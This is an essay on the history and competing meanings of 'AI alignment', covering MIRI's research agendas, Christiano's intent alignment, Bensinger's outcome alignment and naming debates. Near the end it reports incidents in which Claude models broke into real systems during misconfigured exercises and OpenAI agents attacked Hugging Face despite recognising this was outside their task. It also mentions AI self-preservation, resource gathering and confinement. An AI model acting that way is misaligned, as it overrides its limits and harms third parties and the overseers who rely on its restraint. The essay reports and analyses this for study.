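He objected to "AI safety" because it understated how much alignment should be part of building an advanced AI. Engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" for building bridges that don't fall down. He wrote that the problem likewise does not divide into building an advanced AI and then somehow causing it to produce good outcomes. He had made much the same argument against "safe AI" in 2014, and Russell makes this point too with his comparison to fusion.

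The bridge comparison fits Yudkowsky's view better than the rocket comparison does. A crew can finish building a rocket before deciding where to aim it, and he did not want people to think about AI that way. A reader who took the rocket comparison literally might conclude that developers can leave alignment until they have a working system. The comparison does explain why he preferred "alignment" to "control", since builders have to aim something even if it doesn't resist them. The word "alignment" also doesn't specify where to point the AI, which made it suitable for people who disagreed about that.

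### The machine-learning agenda

MIRI wrote its second agenda because of rapid progress in machine learning, in which programmers train a system on data instead of writing rules for it. The 2014 agenda made no assumption about how people would build advanced AI. For the new one, MIRI asked what would happen if techniques like those already in use led to AGI. It hoped this work would also make it easier to collaborate with machine learning researchers.

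Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, asked how to ensure that the behaviour of increasingly capable learning systems "is aligned with the interests of the operators". They took the two main obstacles from Russell's Edge essay: an AI's objective may not match human values, and a capable AI will try to preserve itself and gather resources. They therefore wanted research both on specifying objectives better and on systems that avoid doing much harm when the objective is somewhat wrong. For instance, a team that asks an AI to plan a search for a cure for Parkinson's disease would be happy with a plan to rent computers and search through possible remedies, but not with one to build huge numbers of robotic laboratories that damage the biosphere.

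Several of the eight problems were about limiting the damage from such mistakes. MIRI gave the example of a cooking robot that finds the fridge nearly empty and has to decide whether to cook the cat. The robot could notice that it isn't sure whether cats are food and ask, or it could use a cautious concept of food that leaves out anything unusual. Neither approach requires the robot to understand why people love their cats. Other problems included measuring an AI's side effects and designing an AI that stops when it has done a job well enough.

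The change from "human interests" to "the interests of the operators" was large, at least in wording. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition was a proposal for acting on the wishes of all humanity. In its May announcement, MIRI said much of the new work would be about "task-directed" AI, which carries out limited jobs on instruction rather than trying to improve the whole world. Such an AI has operators, so it makes sense to ask whether it serves their interests.

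But operators can have bad intentions. Wei Dai's objection to "control" applies here too, since an AI that perfectly serves a dangerous person's interests is dangerous. Taylor and colleagues partly dealt with this by writing that AI systems should follow their operators' intentions "without posing risks to society at large". However, they left this condition out of the question that defined their agenda, and anyone who read only the abstract would have missed it.

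MIRI also renamed the 2014 agenda to distinguish it from the newer one. The new title, "Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests", dates from 15 July 2016, according to *Revisions*, MIRI's list of changes to its papers. The older agenda kept "human interests", while the newer one referred to operators. MIRI planned to divide its research time about equally between them.

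## What happened to the word after MIRI adopted it?

By July 2016, both of MIRI's research agendas had "aligning" or "alignment" in their titles. Over the next few years the word spread to a newsletter, a forum, Wikipedia, a popular book and the leading AI laboratories. People also began to mean different things by it, and some now want another name.

### How the word spread

Paul Christiano, who had written about "AI control problems" since 2013, kept that term for several years. In *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, Christiano (2016) described his subject as "the design of safe, efficient AI systems". He later recalled switching to "AI alignment" in 2017, after an email discussion in which Rob Bensinger of MIRI objected to "control" and suggested the new name. This fits davidad's history of the phrase, in which Christiano's blog was still called "AI Control" in 2016 and had become "AI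 Alignment" by 2018. Before the switch, Christiano had used "the alignment problem" only for the problem of building AI that shares human values.

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) dates the first uses of the exact phrase "AI alignment" to around 2016. It credits Yudkowsky, Taylor and colleagues, and Christiano, who were all writing about very advanced AI. Its earliest examples of other academics and industry researchers using the phrase are from 2018.

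Two new projects also adopted the word that year. Shah (2019), in *Alignment newsletter one year retrospective*, recalled sending the first Alignment Newsletter on 9 April 2018 to himself and one test recipient. A year later it had 889 subscribers. The team that runs LessWrong then built a site for technical research, announced as the Alignment Forum on 10 July and launched as the AI Alignment Forum on 29 October (Effective Altruism Forum, *AI Alignment Forum*). It replaced MIRI's Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum (Habryka, 2018, *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*). The organisers wanted the new site to cover more than MIRI's forum had because, as Arnold (2018) wrote in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, agent foundations was only one approach to alignment, and researchers with other approaches needed to be able to talk to each other.

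According to davidad, Wikipedia's editors renamed their section on "motivation control" to "alignment" in April 2020. The writer Brian Christian published *The Alignment Problem* that October. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also published papers about alignment. After four years there, Jan Leike joined OpenAI in early 2021 as "alignment team lead". In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, he said that OpenAI's new "superalignment" team aimed to solve the alignment of superintelligence by mid-2027.

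Stuart Russell, who had given MIRI the word, used it less consistently. Davidad found that Russell later called the problem "robustly beneficial AI", then "provably beneficial AI", and finally "the problem of control", which is in the subtitle of his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. That last phrase is very close to "the control problem", which Bensinger remembers Russell disliking in 2014. Davidad concluded that almost everyone who says "AI alignment" got the phrase at least partly from MIRI. The evidence supports this well for Christiano and the Forum, but the claim is harder to check for the laboratories, where people could also have read Russell.

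Nobody seems to have published a count of how often papers use "AI alignment" compared with "AI safety" or "Friendly AI". The nearest counts group papers by subject, regardless of the terms they use. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of 172 papers, found that researchers began publishing on value alignment in earnest around 2015. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found that three large machine learning conferences accepted over 100 times as many safety papers in 2026 as in 2019. It counted "alignment training" as a kind of safety research, the second most common after interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models).

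### Objectives, intentions and results

According to Bensinger, it gradually became clear that Russell and MIRI had understood "Friendly AI" differently, so they also meant different things by the word that replaced it. Russell was concerned with an AI's objectives. People often took him to mean that programmers should choose the right values and install them, which he considered a dangerous mistake. In *Human-Compatible AI*, Gardels published Russell's reply to an essay asking whose values an aligned AI would have. Russell wanted machines to learn to predict what kind of life each person would prefer, and to treat their predictions as uncertain. He used "value" as economists do, to mean how much someone wants anything, including pizza.

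In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano (2018) called an AI *A* aligned with its operator *H* if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". If A buys apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges, Christiano would still call A aligned because it was trying to get H what H wanted. An aligned AI could also overlook a harmful side effect or make a moral mistake. Improving its knowledge would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. Christiano later called this kind of alignment "intent alignment", including in an interview with AXRP (2021).

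In MIRI's broad sense of "alignment", which Yudkowsky set out on Arbital, an AI is aligned if running it has good results. Bensinger calls this "outcome alignment". He uses "alignment research" for work on "making it possible to safely do ambitious things with sufficiently-capable AI", whether or not the work changes what the AI wants.

Bensinger gave an example that distinguishes these senses. Suppose developers know that their AI wants to kill people, so they limit its abilities. It is too dumb to find a way to kill them, and it can only get more of what it wants by working with them. The AI is misaligned in Russell's sense because its objectives conflict with what people want, and in Christiano's sense because it isn't trying to do what its operators want. Christiano would say the developers had coped with the control problem without solving the alignment problem. But if they can reliably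 get good results from the AI, they have achieved outcome alignment. Bensinger called this a "pretty central example of alignment research", though he was not optimistic about it.

One reader thought it was absurd to call an AI aligned when it might "desperately crave murdering all of us in its heart". Someone replied that many political alliances are like that. The reader is right that "aligned" is an odd way to describe such a machine, but the broad sense works better as the name of a field, because people trying to prevent a disaster would want to know about this method even if they wouldn't call the result "aligned".

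The broad sense also has unclear limits. Bensinger wrote that MIRI's idea of the alignment problem included "boxing", or confining an AI. Elsewhere he said he wouldn't necessarily count figuring out how to keep an AI's computer off every network as alignment, because that involves designing the AI's surroundings rather than the AI itself.

### The argument over the narrow sense

Christiano left so much out because he thought the other problems, such as working out what people really want, were much less urgent and would probably require completely different techniques. Rohin Shah, who wrote the newsletter, agreed that it was useful to separate an AI's motivation from its competence. An AI that is trying to help could still make mistakes, but it seemed much less likely to cause human extinction. Shah also pointed out that people can try to help each other without being able to write down exactly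 what the other person wants, so getting the motivation right might be the more achievable task.

A commenter replied that this division made some crucial problems look unimportant. For example, a well-meaning AI might give people power faster than their morals could adapt, or persuade them with bad philosophical arguments. Christiano partly agreed. He said that nobody should use a definition to lower the priority of other people's research, and that he shouldn't have cited urgency as a reason for his definition. But he still wanted a word for the problem he had defined so that people could discuss it separately, and he suggested "beneficial AI" for the whole field.

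Christiano was much more critical of the Arbital definition. He argued that almost everyone thinks their work helps AI have good results, so almost everyone could say they worked on alignment. The definition would cover AI ethics, and even work on making AI more capable if that improved the results. He also quoted Bensinger as wanting a term that kept people's attention on engineering and away from "garden-variety machine ethics and moral philosophy". The Arbital definition includes moral philosophy, so he seems right to me on this point.

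People also argued about which meaning came first. The commenter said that MIRI's broad sense was older, and that Christiano had caused confusion by narrowing an established term. Christiano pointed to MIRI's agenda of December 2014, which describes an aligned system as one that "reliably pursues beneficial goals", and thought this was practically the same as his own definition. The agenda is older than the Arbital page, but its definition differs from Christiano's because it requires the goals to be beneficial, and an operator can want something harmful. So neither side has a clear claim to the original meaning.

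Bensinger favored the broad sense mainly because he thought researchers should keep thinking about the results they want. A narrow definition might be easier to work with, but he thought it was at best a loose proxy for a good future, and researchers who cared only about the proxy might ignore useful techniques. He also denied that "alignment" naturally refers to intentions. Whether Russia and China are aligned depends on their circumstances and abilities as well as their motives, and engineers align parts that have no goals. English already has words like "benevolent" for good intentions.

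In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) objects to judging alignment by results. Suppose an AI in 2000 had done what its makers wanted and invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If transformers eventually did severe harm, people could decide decades later that the AI had been misaligned all along. Großmann wants people to fix the standard in advance, as courts do when they judge negligence by what somebody could have known at the time. This is a good objection to classifying a particular AI by its results, but it matters less to Bensinger's argument, which is mostly about what researchers should work on.

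The disagreement had little effect on MIRI's research. Christiano said that essentially all of MIRI's work fitted his definition, and in 2018 he and people at MIRI more or less settled on a compromise definition that also covered handling an AI that was trying to do the wrong thing. The larger effect was misunderstanding. For instance, if Christiano said he was optimistic about alignment, a reader who knew only MIRI's definition could think he expected the whole problem to be easy.

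### How MIRI's own meaning changed

Bensinger later suggested that people should simply accept that "the alignment problem" refers to three overlapping efforts:

- intent alignment, or getting an AI to try to do what its user wants
- getting an AI to safely complete a few specific and very difficult tasks, in order to end the period of greatest danger
- CEV-style alignment, or getting an AI to work out fully how to make the future good.

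He called the second the "strawberry problem", after an exercise MIRI used. The exercise is to explain how to use an AI to make two strawberries that are identical down to their cells, without causing anything strange or disruptive. It involves almost no moral philosophy, because hardly anyone disagrees about whether two strawberries match. But the AI would need to be extremely capable, and its developers would have to direct it precisely and stop it from doing anything else.

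Bensinger says MIRI moved toward this second sense because of the rise of deep learning. AI was advancing too quickly for anyone to settle the details of CEV, and the new systems were harder to understand and direct than Yudkowsky had expected in 2001. MIRI still saw some version of CEV as the ultimate goal, but it thought the first advanced AI should do only the minimum needed to stop other AIs from destroying the world, which it called a "pivotal act". In practice, "aligned" came to mean something like "aimable". The 2016 agenda fits this account because it refers to operators and limited tasks.

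MIRI described these ideas on Arbital but did not try hard to popularise them. Bensinger thought this left many people with only a vague idea of what alignment research was for. The plan was also controversial. One reader called an AI that could carry it out a "superintelligent weapon system". Bensinger replied that he usually imagined using AI to develop computer emulations of human brains, which would not involve physically interfering with anyone. By then he no longer believed in the plan, because he thought alignment was too hard, and he favoured international agreements to ban dangerous technology instead.

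### One word for two jobs

Another critic complained that "alignment" covers both getting an AI to do what its makers intend, good or bad, and choosing goals that would lead to the best future. The critic proposed calling the first "aimability" and the second "goalcraft", and compared combining them to having one field for people who design car engines and people who decide where to drive. In the critic's Twitter polls, people split about evenly over which of the two "alignment" meant. The critic feared that researchers would choose to work on aimability, where they could more easily show progress, and leave the choice of goals to extremists.

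Yudkowsky had made a similar distinction in 2001 between the content of Friendliness and the structure that would make an AI want to learn it, but he kept both under one name. According to Bensinger, he still didn't want "alignment" to mean only doing what a particular person wants. Bensinger saw an advantage in that narrower meaning, since it makes clear that people could use an aligned AI to do bad things. But Yudkowsky worried that idealistic young people might conclude that alignment was for those "trying to make AI Useful To Powerful People", and that anyone who wanted AI to be good for the world should join a movement like e/acc, which wants to speed up AI development.

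Academics have made similar complaints. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) argues that "alignment" makes the public think of moral harmony between AI and humanity, while researchers usually measure something much narrower, such as how well a model learns people's stated preferences. LaCroix's *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats "AI alignment" as another name for the value alignment problem, although Yudkowsky had separated the two on Arbital.

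Jha and colleagues found three ideals under the one name: an AI that reliably does its tasks, an AI that doesn't worsen harmful social trends, and an AI that doesn't pursue goals leading to a takeover. They argue that work toward one can set back another. For example, researchers who worry about misinformation might want language models to make fewer false statements, but researchers who worry about a takeover might object if the same work made models more capable without adding safeguards. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, also studied 6,442 conference papers and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics.

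### Proposals for another name

Some people would rather call the whole field "AGI safety" and keep "alignment" for one part of it. The post *Branding* makes this case, and also warns that people could take even "value alignment" too literally. For example, they might think that an AI with human values must fall in love, when it should be helping people to do so. A commenter had heard from a friend that military leaders in Washington disliked the word "safety". The post's author replied that DARPA, the American military's research agency, has programmes with names like "Safe Genes", but that DARPA might not be representative.

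A researcher who preferred "alignment" objected that "safety" might lead people to build an AI that was safe but useless. They would call an AGI "safe" if deploying it had at most a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, a much weaker standard than most people mean by the word. One reader replied that "alignment" had already lost its intended meaning, because OpenAI had used it for training a language model to follow instructions. The reader thought "safety" at least got people thinking about AI doing unintended harm.

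Adding "existential" to the field's name would make clear how large the danger is. In a discussion of the forum post *Don't call it AI alignment*, a commenter quoted Bensinger as accepting "AGI existential safety", which he thought was the most popular of the fairly clear names for making the arrival of AGI go well. Bensinger still liked "AI alignment" for the technical side. But many people think "existential risk" means only extinction, when it also includes a future that is permanently much worse than it could have been.

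### How people used the word in 2026

Anthropic used "alignment" for how its models are disposed to think and act. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examined four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The instructions said there was no internet access, but the exercises were misconfigured. In July, Anthropic described the three incidents it had found by then as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe the targets were simulated. By September it had decided that the models were misaligned, because they had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

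Anthropic changed its assessment of those three incidents because it no longer thought the models had made an honest mistake. That reasoning is close to Christiano's distinction between an AI's motives and its knowledge. The harm was the same in both assessments, so Anthropic was not judging alignment by results. It also treated alignment as a separate layer of defence from secure infrastructure, and wrote that "Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail".

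OpenAI used the word in more than one way. In a job posting quoted in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, a news report from February 2026, it described its Alignment team's work as getting AI to "robustly follow human intent", which is roughly Christiano's sense. On its alignment blog, OpenAI said it also wanted systems to be controllable and "aligned with human values", which is broader. In 2024 it had created a separate "mission alignment" team to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

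METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, used the term "misalignment incident" for an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. The agents had recognised that the attack was outside their intended task, but continued. Großmann notes that OpenAI and METR both count unauthorised or deceptive behaviour as misalignment even if it does no harm. MIRI still used "alignment" for a much larger problem, calling for a halt to AI development "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". Großmann objects that this treats alignment as something people can solve once and for all, when they will have to keep working on it as AI and society change.
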